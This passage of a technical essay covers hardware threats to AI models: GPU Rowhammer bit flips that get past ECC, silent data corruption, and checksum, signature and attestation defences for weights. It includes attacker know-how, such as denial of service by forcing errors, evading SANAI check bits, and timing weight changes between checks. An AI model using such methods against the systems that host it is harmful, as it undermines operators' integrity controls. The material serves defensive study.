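An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can do so without getting past ECC. Each detected uncorrectable error on the A6000 ends all work on the card, including any model another customer is running. Lin and colleagues calculated the downtime this would cause on a cloud server that takes 0.3 hours to recover. At 23.5 errors a day, the card runs for an average of 1.02 hours between failures, so the share of time lost is 0.3/(1.02 + 0.3), or 22.7%, which is about 5.5 hours a day.

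Each bank also has only eight spare rows, and every detected error uses one. After the ninth error in a bank, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. The attack reached that point within 18 hours. The team notes that a dishonest owner could use this to get a free new card.

None of these are false alarms, because bits did flip each time, so a low false alarm rate doesn't protect a service from being stopped repeatedly. The argument for hardware-style alarms depends on stopping being less harmful than using wrong data, but stopping becomes more harmful when an attacker can decide how often it happens. Ending only the affected program would reduce the damage to other users. NVIDIA lists such a feature, error containment, among those it introduced with its recent chip generations, but the four workstation cards don't support it.

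Corrected errors could give an earlier warning, since single flips are far more common than double ones and nothing has to crash first. But Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors and then mostly stops increasing. With ECC off, they caused at most about 1,500 flips an hour on this card. If corrected errors arrived at a similar rate, the counter would become unreliable within a few hours. An administrator who checks it often would still see an obvious jump, but one who compares weekly totals could badly underestimate an attack.

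Any user of the card can read the counter without special rights, so an attacker can use it to learn when a bit flip has succeeded. The counter also recorded the silent error as a successful repair, just as it did the harmless errors.

### Which cards are affected, and NVIDIA's response

*GPUThor* caused no flips on any of the other cards the team tried, including the A30 (HBM2 memory), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and several newer cards with GDDR6. The A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 had no flips either, even though they belong to the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards. So neither the generation nor the type of memory fully predicts which cards are at risk.

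The unaffected cards may have better built-in countermeasures or less sensitive memory, or this particular attack may not suit them.

The A100, a data-center card, matters more for large AI models than any workstation card. *GPUHammer* produced no bit flips on it, but Lin and colleagues point out that it also relies on SECDED-level protection. If someone flipped three bits in one block on an A100, ECC could miss the error in the same way, but nobody in these experiments did this.

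The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarized the guidance for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, now together with the IOMMU, and advises owners to watch for corrected errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. NVIDIA also suggests data-center cards where security matters most. OSG warns that ECC alone isn't a complete defense and that a driver update alone won't fix the problem.

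According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host computer. "Substantially limit" seems fair, since the IOMMU stops the version of the attack that uses detected errors, and 94 of the 95 errors were detected. "Block" is too strong, because the version that used the one silent error still worked with the IOMMU on.

### Stronger codes

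Server memory can correct errors of many bits with a well-known method called Chipkill, which spreads each protected block across several memory chips. If one chip fails completely, the code can rebuild the missing part from the others. Lin and colleagues suggest something similar for graphics cards. But a graphics card fetches each piece of data from a single memory chip, so there are no other chips to rebuild it from. Sullivan and colleagues therefore call correcting a whole failed chip expensive and impractical on these cards.

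The proposed codes make better use of the existing check bits by taking advantage of the way natural errors cluster in HBM2. The best of them cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. They probably wouldn't slow the card down, and they add only modestly to the circuitry, so they look like a very good trade for protecting weights against accidental corruption. The improvement is much weaker evidence of protection against attacks, because it depends on errors following natural patterns, and an attacker can flip bits in other patterns.

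Memory chips can also prevent flips by counting how often programs access each row and refreshing the neighboring rows in time. Lin and colleagues think this could be effective against *GPUThor*, but nobody has yet measured how much it would slow a graphics card or how much memory it would use. They also mention integrity checks on the memory's contents, which could detect corrupted data even when an attack flips more bits than SECDED can handle.

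## Detecting wrong arithmetic during inference

Memory error checking doesn't detect mistakes in the processor's arithmetic. If a faulty circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory controller computes valid check bits for 13, and every later read passes the check.

Most software relies on processors either computing correctly or stopping. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some processor cores at Google kept running but occasionally produced wrong results because of minor manufacturing defects. According to the paper's abstract, factory tests had missed these errors. Meta, then called Facebook, published its own study that year, and both companies found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

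The same problem later appeared in AI training on graphics processors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2024 Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. The largest version trained on about 16,000 GPUs. If they all ran throughout, that is one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, not counting undetected corruption.

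Testing the hardware before use doesn't solve this problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which draws on training at ByteDance, reports that the faults often appear later, as GPUs age. They also depend on the data, so a GPU can pass a general stress test and then fail on a particular training input. The paper's diagnostic tool therefore reruns the exact workload and data that triggered the fault, and it has handled 40 incidents in production. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues aim to detect faults while training continues, and describe existing methods as too slow or too inaccurate for language models.

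### What faulty hardware does to a language model

Ma and colleagues got access to fifteen machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service for computing incorrectly. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same operations in the same order on both, so any difference in the results had to come from the fault.

Nine of the fifteen machines made errors in the forward pass, the part of training that does the same computation as inference. The worst got 2.9% of the output values wrong in attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. Another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong. The errors came in bursts, and at one machine's worst moment, its wrong values differed from the right ones by an average of 1,120 times the right value.

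When the team trained a model from scratch, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked identical on every faulty machine to the healthy machine's, even as the weights diverged. They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the healthy machine's, but one faulty machine produced a model that scored 0% on two of the sets, where the healthy machine's model scored 91% and 87%. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

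The evidence on inference comes mostly from faults that researchers inject. Huang and colleagues found that language models are most vulnerable while they read the prompt and produce the first word, since everything afterward builds on both. Layers that reduce the number of activations amplified errors, while layers that increase the number dampened them. A brief fault may corrupt only one answer, but a defective GPU can keep corrupting answers until someone takes it out of service.

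### Checking a multiplication with sums

Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In a study of training, Altenbernd and colleagues cite a range of 43% to 97% of execution time. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a way to check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Their method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, works by comparing sums.

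Let *A* hold the activations, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* hold the weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

1. Add up the columns of *A*, which gives 4 and 6.
2. Multiply that row of sums by *B*. The results are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
3. Multiply *A* by *B* in the normal way, which gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
4. Add up the columns of this result. They come to 62 and 72, which match.

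The sums match because adding the rows before multiplying gives the same answer as adding them afterward. If a fault flips one bit of the 50 and makes it 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the check fails.

The failed check shows that the second column is too high by 8, but not which entry is wrong. The same check on the rows can find it. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by those sums gives the expected row totals, 41 and 93. The faulty result has row totals of 41 and 101, so the error must be in the second row and second column. Subtracting 8 from that entry restores the correct value of 50.

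*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that can locate the error from the rows alone. It adds a weighted sum, in which the first entry counts once, the second twice, and so on. For the second row, the weighted sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the faulty row gives 159. The weighted sum is off by 16 and the plain sum by 8, so the error is in entry 16/8 = 2.

This repair assumes at most one serious error per row, and with more it can fail in the same way as Hamming's code. In a wider matrix, equal errors in the first and third entries of a row would also give a ratio of 2, so the repair would damage a correct second entry.

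Errors can also cancel out, much as two flips defeat a parity bit. If the 22 becomes 14 and the 50 becomes 58, the second column still adds up to 72, though the row sums would reveal the errors. But if the 19 also becomes 27 and the 43 becomes 35, every row and column total is correct even though all four entries are wrong. This pattern is more likely to come from an attacker than from an accident. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) constructs two cases that checksums miss, using errors of plus or minus a power of two, the change a single flipped bit makes to a whole number.

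In theory, the column check adds very little computation. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications and about as many additions, while the check takes only about 50 million steps. But Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 11.98% on an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI chip, compared with more than 200% for doing all the work twice.

The saving shrinks when a model generates one word at a time for one user, because *A* then has a single row. Adding up its columns gives back the same row, so the column check repeats the multiplication. The row check avoids this because the weights in *B* stay the same from one word to the next, and an operator can add up the rows of *B* once and reuse the sums.

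### Why the check needs a tolerance

The sums in the example match exactly because they involve only small whole numbers, but most language models use number formats that round. Between 256 and 512, for instance, the BF16 format can store only even whole numbers. If two entries in a column should both be 257, the processor stores each as 256, and they add up to 512. The separate calculation, done in a more precise format, gives 514, so the sums differ by 2 even though the hardware is working correctly.

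The check therefore has to allow some difference, and it misses any fault smaller than that tolerance. The classical tolerance grows with *K* × *u*, where *K* is the number of products summed in each entry and *u* is the relative rounding error of the format. Its proof requires *Ku* to be at most 0.01. With *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers, but 4 for FP16 and 32 for BF16, so the formula gives no valid tolerance for the two formats that language models commonly use.

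For this reason, Ma and colleagues used 32-bit numbers when they tested the check on their fifteen faulty machines. The check raised frequent alarms on only one of them. With BF16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

That is a poor result, but we can't tell from it how many errors the check missed. Ma and colleagues suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance or happened outside the matrix multiplications. There may also have been fewer errors to find, because these faults seem to depend on how busy the processors are, and the extra checking left them less busy. One machine made errors only rarely when the team compared results after every part of a layer, but made them at every step when the team compared less often.

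Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance by measurement instead. The study multiplied random BF16 matrices on a healthy GPU 20,000 times, recorded about 80 million differences between sums, and extrapolated to a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the results:

| Where the bits flipped | One flip: caught | Four flips: caught |
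|---|---|---|
| top four exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| bottom four exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| top four fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| bottom three fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla had set a target of catching 90% of single exponent flips. The check caught 76%.

A check can miss a flip in the top exponent bits because some of those flips shrink a number instead of enlarging it. The matrices held random values between −1 and 1, so a typical output was about 21 (√4096/3). Khosla's tolerance was 3.14 × 10⁻⁶ times the total size of all the products in a row (about 4.2 million), so an error had to exceed about 13 to be detected. If a flip turns an output of 10 into almost zero, the error is 10 and the check passes.

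These percentages are for random matrices on one type of GPU, and Khosla warns against using the same tolerance on other hardware. Real faults may also be harder to detect than these percentages suggest. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that later additions mask a fault in the middle of a long sum, and that hardware errors are often much smaller than the flipped bit suggests.

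Khosla's analysis program also had a bug that anyone building such an alarm could repeat. Some flips made the difference between the sums infinite or not a number, which is a clear sign of a fault. But the program checked whether the difference was greater than the tolerance, and for these values the result was false. In the worst case, it missed 14 of 100 faults that it should have reported.

Gao and colleagues calculate a new tolerance for each multiplication from the average, smallest and largest values in the matrices. For BF16, their tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. Their check caught every flip in the top four exponent bits and at most 20% in the lowest one, with no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 in 100,000. Khosla's check caught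 only 83% of flips in the same four bits. Neither paper explains the difference, though the matrices and tolerances were different.

Checking results before they are rounded would help more than refining the formula. AI chips usually add up BF16 products in a 32-bit format and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the unrounded result could reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller. But the check has to be part of the multiplication program, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* notes that the programs that do most of the multiplying in training come from chip vendors and can't be modified.

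In models compressed to 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers, the chip adds up the products exactly, without rounding. A healthy chip therefore never produces a checksum mismatch, so the check needs no tolerance. For this arithmetic, a checksum is very similar to the parity check on memory.

### A cheaper check that limits the size of each output

Checksums compare two sums that should be equal. A simpler check is to test whether each output is small enough to be possible. Each entry of the matrix product *AB* comes from one row of *A* and one column of *B*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entry's magnitude can't exceed the row's length times the column's length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

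In the earlier example, the longest row of *A* is (3, 4), with length 5, and the longest column of *B* is (6, 8), with length 10, so no entry of the product can exceed 50. The check catches an error that changes the 50 to 58, but it misses an error of the same size that changes the 19 to 27, because 27 is still below 50. The column checksum would catch the second error, because the first column would add up to 70 instead of 62.

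Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, compared this limit with Gao and colleagues' checksum on four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used 2,000 prompts, half math problems and half reading comprehension. In each of the 64,000 runs per method, they flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 neighboring outputs of one layer, either while the model read the prompt or while it wrote the answer.

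The limit detected 99% as many faults as the checksum did, but both methods missed some faults that changed the model's text, including flips in the low fraction bits. Neither raised a false alarm in any fault-free run.

Such a loose limit does surprisingly well, almost matching the checksum. The team suggests that the checksum's tolerance may be just as loose in these layers. Their choice of faults probably matters too, because they picked the bit position at random. A flip in a high exponent bit often makes a number so large that any limit would catch it, and neither method can detect most flips in the low fraction bits, so only the flips in between can show a difference between the two methods.

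Checksums slowed inference by about 6% to 13%, while the limit slowed it by less than 5%, and hardly at all on the two larger models in the speed test. The difference nearly disappeared when the server handled 64 requests at once. These figures exclude the time spent calculating the tolerance or limit. The team timed that separately and found that the limit took about a third as long to calculate as the tolerance.

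The limit did much worse on Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each word through only the highest-scoring few. The limit detected only 55% as many router faults as the checksum. A small error can change which experts score highest without making any score unusually large, so a check on size alone is poorly suited to the router.

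### How many faults to miss for fewer false alarms

*TrainSDC* describes in detail the tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms. It covers training and doesn't use checksums, but any check with a tolerance has the same tradeoff.

One of its checks compares the GPUs that are training copies of the same model. It measures how much each monitored layer changes the overall size of the activations, and raises an alarm if one GPU differs too much from the others. The team took the largest difference seen in normal training and multiplied it by a safety factor to get the alarm threshold. These are the results for Llama 3.2-1B:

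| Safety factor | False alarms in 200 healthy steps | Faults caught, 10 wrong values each | Faults caught, 100,000 wrong values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

Raising the threshold factor from 1 to 1.5 removed most of the false alarms, but also meant that almost two thirds of the small faults were no longer detected. Raising it to 2.5, the value the team chose, removed the remaining false alarms without missing any more faults. On Qwen3-0.6B, the increase to 1.5 cut false alarms from 17 to 0 without missing any additional faults. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't always mean more missed faults, so measuring several before choosing one is worthwhile.

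The other check recalculates the queries and keys, the activations that determine how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. It compares short fingerprints of the original and recalculated results and raises an alarm if they differ. The comparison needs no tolerance, because the same calculation on healthy hardware should give exactly the same bits. The check caught every fault the team injected into the queries and keys.

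Together, the two checks caught 71.2% of the faults injected into the forward pass on Llama and 62.9% on Qwen. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps, or 0.061%, but with only one alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The checks caught about 42% of faults that corrupted 10 values and about 82% of those that corrupted 100,000.

Missing a third of the faults did little harm in this case. With 10 wrong values per fault, the trained models were almost as good as models trained without faults. With 100,000, training broke down completely without protection but finished close to normal with it. This benefit came partly from a separate measure that makes errors in the backward pass less damaging. Later training steps can also correct some of the damage from a missed fault, whereas during inference the user may already have the wrong answer.

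Of the two checks, recalculating the queries and keys would work the same way during inference. Comparing GPUs requires several of them to run the same model in step, so it wouldn't work on a server that answers a request on a single GPU.

Recalculating on the same GPU could also miss an error, because a lasting defect might produce the same wrong answer twice. *TrainSDC* assumes that a fault is brief and won't affect both calculations identically, but the GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild* had lasting defects that certain data triggered. Using a different GPU for the second calculation would avoid this problem. Ma and colleagues, who found checksums unreliable, recommend a similar approach for training, in which a spare copy of the model repeats the work of one GPU after another.

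### Operations that stay unchecked

Checksums work because adding and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying and then adding. Many other steps in a language model lack this property, including softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and the steps that rescale activations between layers. In their training study, Altenbernd and colleagues describe suitable checks for such operations as difficult or impossible to define.

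Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues also left the matrix multiplications inside attention unchecked, because the software they used, FlashAttention, merges them with the softmax into a single program. This is a serious gap, because faults in attention scores and proportions made up 29% of all missed faults in *TrainSDC*, and making the faults larger didn't help to catch them. ATTNChecker, a checksum method built for attention, slowed training by 7.65% on Llama and 36.70% on Qwen in the *TrainSDC* team's tests. With small faults, the models deviated almost as much as they did with no protection, though many of the faults were in parts of the calculation that ATTNChecker doesn't cover.

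A missed error can also outlast the calculation that caused it. Language models store the keys and related activations for earlier words and reuse them for each new word. If a wrong value gets into this store, every later multiplication that uses it can be correct and pass its check. When Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues made the models recalculate these activations for every word, fewer faults changed the text.

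Operators who can't check everything could start with the most vulnerable parts of the computation. Huang and colleagues propose checksums only for layers that keep or reduce the number of activations. They also suggest producing the first word twice and comparing the results before continuing. Checking a few layers may be enough to find defective GPUs, because a lasting defect will probably affect one of those layers eventually, but it wouldn't protect every answer in the meantime.

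None of these checks is as independent as a memory controller. The sums usually run on the same chip as the multiplication, so a defect could corrupt the check too. Ma and colleagues avoided this by making all their comparisons on the healthy machine. A failed checksum also doesn't interrupt the processor by itself, so the model keeps running unless someone has written code to stop it.

### Correct multiplication with the wrong weights

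A checksum can pass while the model is using corrupted weights. Suppose the 8 in *B* flips to 9 before the multiplication starts. The columns of the result now add up to 62 and 78, and the separate calculation gives the same sums because it uses the same corrupted *B*. The processor has multiplied correctly, but the model's answer may be wrong.

The check does catch the flip if the operator added up the rows of *B* before it happened and kept the sums, 11 and 15. The predicted row totals are then 41 and 93, but the actual rows add up to 43 and 97. Sums calculated in advance to save time can therefore also serve as a rough check on the stored weights. This check still misses changes smaller than the rounding tolerance, and an attacker who can replace the weights may be able to replace the sums too.

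## Detecting changed weights: checksums, keyed codes, signatures and attestation

A check that compares weights with a reference copy fails if an attacker can replace the reference too, so its strength depends on how hard it is to forge a match. The four main tools are checksums, keyed codes, signatures and attestation, and a pass means something different for each.

A plain checksum of the weights can be as simple as their sum. Like the sums that check a multiplication, it misses changes that cancel out, and an attacker can choose such changes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this. It turns any amount of data into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint, though, so it only protects against tampering if the reference fingerprint is stored where the attacker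 can't change it.

A keyed check adds a secret key to the calculation. An attacker without the key can't work out the right value for altered weights, so the value can be stored in memory beside the weights. However, the checking program also needs the key, and anyone who takes over that program can forge a valid value for altered weights. An attacker may also be able to restore an older version of the model along with its check value, which is still valid.

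A publisher signs a model's fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalog so that customers can confirm that a trusted source published a model and nobody has altered it since. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that every fine-tuned or compressed version needs a new signature. Several organizations may also have to vouch for the same model, such as its developer, the company that fine-tuned it and the company that runs it. A publisher can also unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

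Attestation lets a customer check remotely that a server is running the expected software on genuine hardware. The hardware measures the software it starts, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that belongs to the chip. The attestation covers the weights only if the software also measures them and includes that measurement.

| Tool | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
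|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | An accident probably hasn't changed the data | An attacker changed the data and the checksum |
| Keyed check | Nobody without the key changed the data | An attacker has the key or restored an old version |
| Signature on the file | The holder of the private key approved this file | The weights changed after the file was checked |
| Attestation | The hardware reported this software when it signed | Something changed later, or an attacker has the chip's key |

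### SANAI: check bits hidden in the weights

A fingerprint can show that weights have changed but can't restore them. RADAR, a 2021 method by Jingtao Li and colleagues, limited the damage from changed weights. It divided the weights into groups, kept a two-bit checksum for each group, and set the whole group to zero if its checksum no longer matched. This removes the unchanged weights in the group along with the corrupted one. A two-bit checksum has only four possible values, so some changes go undetected.

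Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, describe a way to restore the original values without using any extra memory. They designed it for weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. The version that defends language models against attacks works like this:

1. Find the layers where bit flips do the most damage. For language models, the team scores each layer by how large its weights are and how strongly they affect the model's error.
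2. Use a secret key to sort the weights of those layers into groups of 12, so that neighboring weights usually end up in different groups.
3. Take the top four bits of each weight, which makes 48 bits per group, and calculate 88 check bits from them. The code is a BCH code, a relative of Hamming's that can correct more errors. This one corrects up to 12 wrong bits in a group.
4. Scramble the check bits with the secret key and hide them in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers.

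The simplest form of the last step hides one check bit in the lowest bit of one of these carrier weights. The method compares the check bit with a secret bit produced from the key, and stores 0 if they are equal or 1 if they differ. If both bits are 1, for example, it stores 0, so a carrier weight of 77 (01001101 in binary) becomes 76 (01001100). When the computer loads the model, it produces the same secret bit from the key and compares it with the stored bit to recover the check bit. It then uses the recovered check bits to repair each group. Without the key, the stored bits look random.

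The code uses almost two check bits for every bit it protects, far more than server memory does. The check bits fit only because the method leaves most of the model unprotected. Each protected weight needs 4 × 88/48, or about 7.3, check bits, and each carrier holds five in the main version. Each protected weight therefore needs about 1.5 carriers, which limits protection to about 41% of the weights. The paper gives a limit of 48%, which is correct when the code protects only the top three bits. To go beyond the limit, the method has to put some check bits into the protected layers.

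Hiding check bits also changes the model file, so it no longer matches the original publisher's hash. Whoever adds the protection has to approve and sign the new version.

The team tested detection and repair on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with 10% of the weights protected. They flipped the sign bits of 1 to 100 randomly chosen weights, running 20 trials for each number of flips. The method detected the damage and restored every weight exactly in every trial. It raised no false alarms in about 11.9 million groups of undamaged weights.

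These results are as good as they could be, but the test was easy. All the flips landed in protected layers, and no number of sign flips could have overwhelmed the code, because it can correct 12 errors and a group of 12 weights has only 12 sign bits. The test mostly shows that the software implements the mathematics correctly. The lack of false alarms isn't surprising either, because the check, like parity, needs no tolerance.

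A harder test used the attack from *SilentStriker*, which makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 bit flips cut the score on multiple-choice questions from 70% to 37%, and the repair restored it to 70%.

### What happens when the attacker knows the layout

To defeat the code, an attacker has to put at least 13 errors into one group, which means flipping a second bit in at least one weight. This is much easier if the attacker knows which weights belong together. Rahaman and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, with 40% of the weights protected. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The undamaged model scored 17.65. These are the scores after the attempted repair:

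| Errors | Public layout | Secret layout, attacker has no key | Secret layout, attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

In the public layout, each group contains neighboring weights. Even with this layout, the attack needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to an unprotected model. When the layout was secret and the attacker didn't have the key, the errors scattered so widely that no group had more than three, and the code repaired them all.

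According to the paper, an attacker who has the key does less damage per broken group than one who faces the public layout. That was true at 260 and 650 errors, but not at the other four sizes. At 1,300 errors, the attacker with the key did more than three times as much damage per broken group. I wouldn't count on the secret layout to help at all once the key is out. The check still detected tampering by an attacker with the key, but couldn't undo it.

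### Protecting only part of a model

The other way to evade the code is to attack weights it doesn't cover. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten sign flips cut the score from 71% to 27%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference because the attacked layer was not protected. Protecting 30% covered that layer, and the code repaired the damage completely.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this problem in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, flipping three chosen bits cut one model's success rate from 88% to zero in 50 trials, while flipping 300 random bits did little harm. The team then protected different parts of the models, each time rebuilding the attack using only the weights still exposed, as a real attacker probably would.

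For a model that outputs movements directly, protecting the final layers was useless, because an attacker could still throw the movements far off course with only three flips in an early layer. Protecting that early layer as well, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, raised the number of flips needed to 100. Protecting 20.6% of the weights did no better, so the choice of layers mattered more than the number of weights protected.

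Protecting the early layer alone, 3.1% of the weights, also worked fairly well in full simulated tasks. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials after three flips and 60% after 100, compared with 90% with no flips. When a random selection of weights of about the same size was protected instead, it succeeded in only 10% after three flips. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so they are rough.

The same idea failed on π0, a model that builds up its movements in several steps. Protecting 14% of the part that generates movements didn't stop the attack, which moved elsewhere. But π0 was already harder to break, taking about 100 flips without protection.

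All of these results assume perfect protection, since the team barred the attack from changing the protected weights. They suggest that partial protection can make a model much safer with little overhead, but only after someone has attacked the protected model and checked where the damage moves.

Gao and colleagues consider partial protection partly because covering everything takes space. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, one parity byte for every eight bytes of data would add about 0.9 GB, because each small block gets its own check. An operator who only wants to detect changes could instead keep a 32-byte SHA-256 fingerprint for each megabyte of the model, which would take about 224 kilobytes in total. The main burden of full coverage would then be the time it takes to read and hash the weights.

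### Watching the activations for signs of changed weights

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the effects of changed weights. Small counters on the chip record statistics about each layer's activations, such as how many are close to zero and how spread out they are. A classifier compares these with statistics from healthy runs to detect tampering.

How well this works depends on which bit flips. These are the results for 32-bit weights:

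| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The flips that are hardest to detect usually do the least damage, so missing them is less worrying. False alarms are a bigger problem. In another test, with a single random flip in an image classifier, the detector was right 91.3% of the time and had a false alarm rate of 4.2%. At that rate, a healthy system running 1,000 checks an hour would raise about 42 false alarms, while an exact comparison of the weights would raise almost none.

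Detection was less reliable on language models, with accuracy between 74% and 95%, and repair was much worse. The method replaces unusually large weights with the layer's average. This brought ResNet-50, an image classifier, back from 5.2% to 72.5% accuracy, close to its original 75.3%, but Llama-3.2-1B recovered only from 22% to 27%, far below its original 67.3%. The average is a poor substitute for the exact value, and errors build up from layer to layer in a language model.

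An advantage of the monitor is that it keeps its few kilobytes of data in on-chip memory, which is not vulnerable to Rowhammer, unlike the larger external memory that holds the weights. Its overhead does not depend on how many bits an attacker flips. The team estimates that it adds less than 4% to chip area, less than 3% to energy use, and about 10% to inference time.

The team measured these detection rates in software that combined three machine-learning methods, but the overhead figures are for a circuit with a tiny neural network meant to imitate that combination. The circuit may well detect less. For weights that aren't supposed to change, it makes more sense to compare them with the reference copy and use this kind of monitor as a backup.

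### How often to check

A comparison only checks the weights at the moment it runs. Spoczynski and Melara note that existing systems mostly verify a model before use and do little or no checking afterward. The obvious improvement is to repeat the check while the model is running.

Checking the weights repeatedly could take very little time. A graphics card that reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, the speed of one version of NVIDIA's H100, can read 70 GB of weights in about 21 milliseconds. If memory speed were the only limit, one full check a minute would use about 0.035% of the card's time. A language model reads nearly all of its weights each time it produces a word, so each check would take about as long as producing one more word.

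A changed weight could, however, stay in use for up to a minute, long enough for the model to run almost 2,900 times and produce that many words for each user it was serving. Checking once a second would cut that to at most a second and use about 2.1% of the card's time. Checking ten times a second would use 21%.

An attacker could also change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Checking at unpredictable times makes this riskier, but with an average of one check a minute, a six-second change would still go undetected about nine times out of ten.

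Besides memory speed, the design of SHA-256 limits how fast a model can be hashed. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks and must finish each block before starting the next. For 70 GB, that means about 1.1 billion steps in a row, so a graphics card can't use its ability to run thousands of operations at once. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The computer splits the model into pieces, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. If a weight changes, so does the final fingerprint, and the operator can follow the mismatches down the tree to the damaged piece.

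Spoczynski and Melara at Intel designed software that verifies models on the graphics card. They say that verifying a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a graphics card. This seems plausible, since just moving 100 GB to the card over the 32 GB-per-second connection they describe would take about three seconds.

The paper's other argument is about security. If an ordinary processor checks the model and then sends it to the graphics card, an attacker can change it on the way. Hashing the weights on the card that will use them removes that opportunity, but the paper's diagrams overstate the protection by showing no gap between checking the weights and using them. In the paper's sample code, the program reads the model file to hash it and then reads it again to load the model, so a change between the two reads would go undetected. The weights can also change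 after loading. One of the paper's examples repeats the check every 30 seconds, which shortens this exposure but doesn't remove it.

### Checking weights as the chip reads them

Protected memory avoids this gap because it checks each piece of data on every read. Rahaman and colleagues designed a hardware version of *SANAI* that does the same for weights. It monitors the connection between the memory and the chip's multiplication unit, checks the weights in blocks of 16, and raises an alarm if a block doesn't match its check bits. In a design for a small AI chip, it added 0.41% to the area and didn't slow the chip down.

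The hardware detects errors but leaves the repair to software. The team found that a version that repaired blocks immediately made a wrong repair, without reporting it, in 44% to 47% of blocks with too many errors. Ordinary error-correcting memory carries the same risk. But the alarm is only advisory, and unlike a non-maskable interrupt, it has no effect if the software ignores it.

The hardware version is also vulnerable to some deliberate changes, despite its secret key. With ordinary parity, an attacker can flip one data bit and the parity bit together, and the check still passes. Scrambling the parity bit with a secret bit doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can flip the stored bit without knowing its unscrambled value. The same attack works on the hardware version's code, but it needs at least five flips in one block. The blocks follow the order in which the chip reads the weights,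 so someone who knows the design could work out which bits to flip.

Flipping five specific bits would be difficult with Rowhammer but easy for someone who can write to memory. The software version makes the attack harder by keeping the groups secret. A cryptographic keyed check would stop it, because an attacker without the key couldn't predict how the check value should change. The paper presents *SANAI* as fault protection with some access control, and doesn't claim a cryptographic guarantee.

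### Attacks after the model has passed its checks

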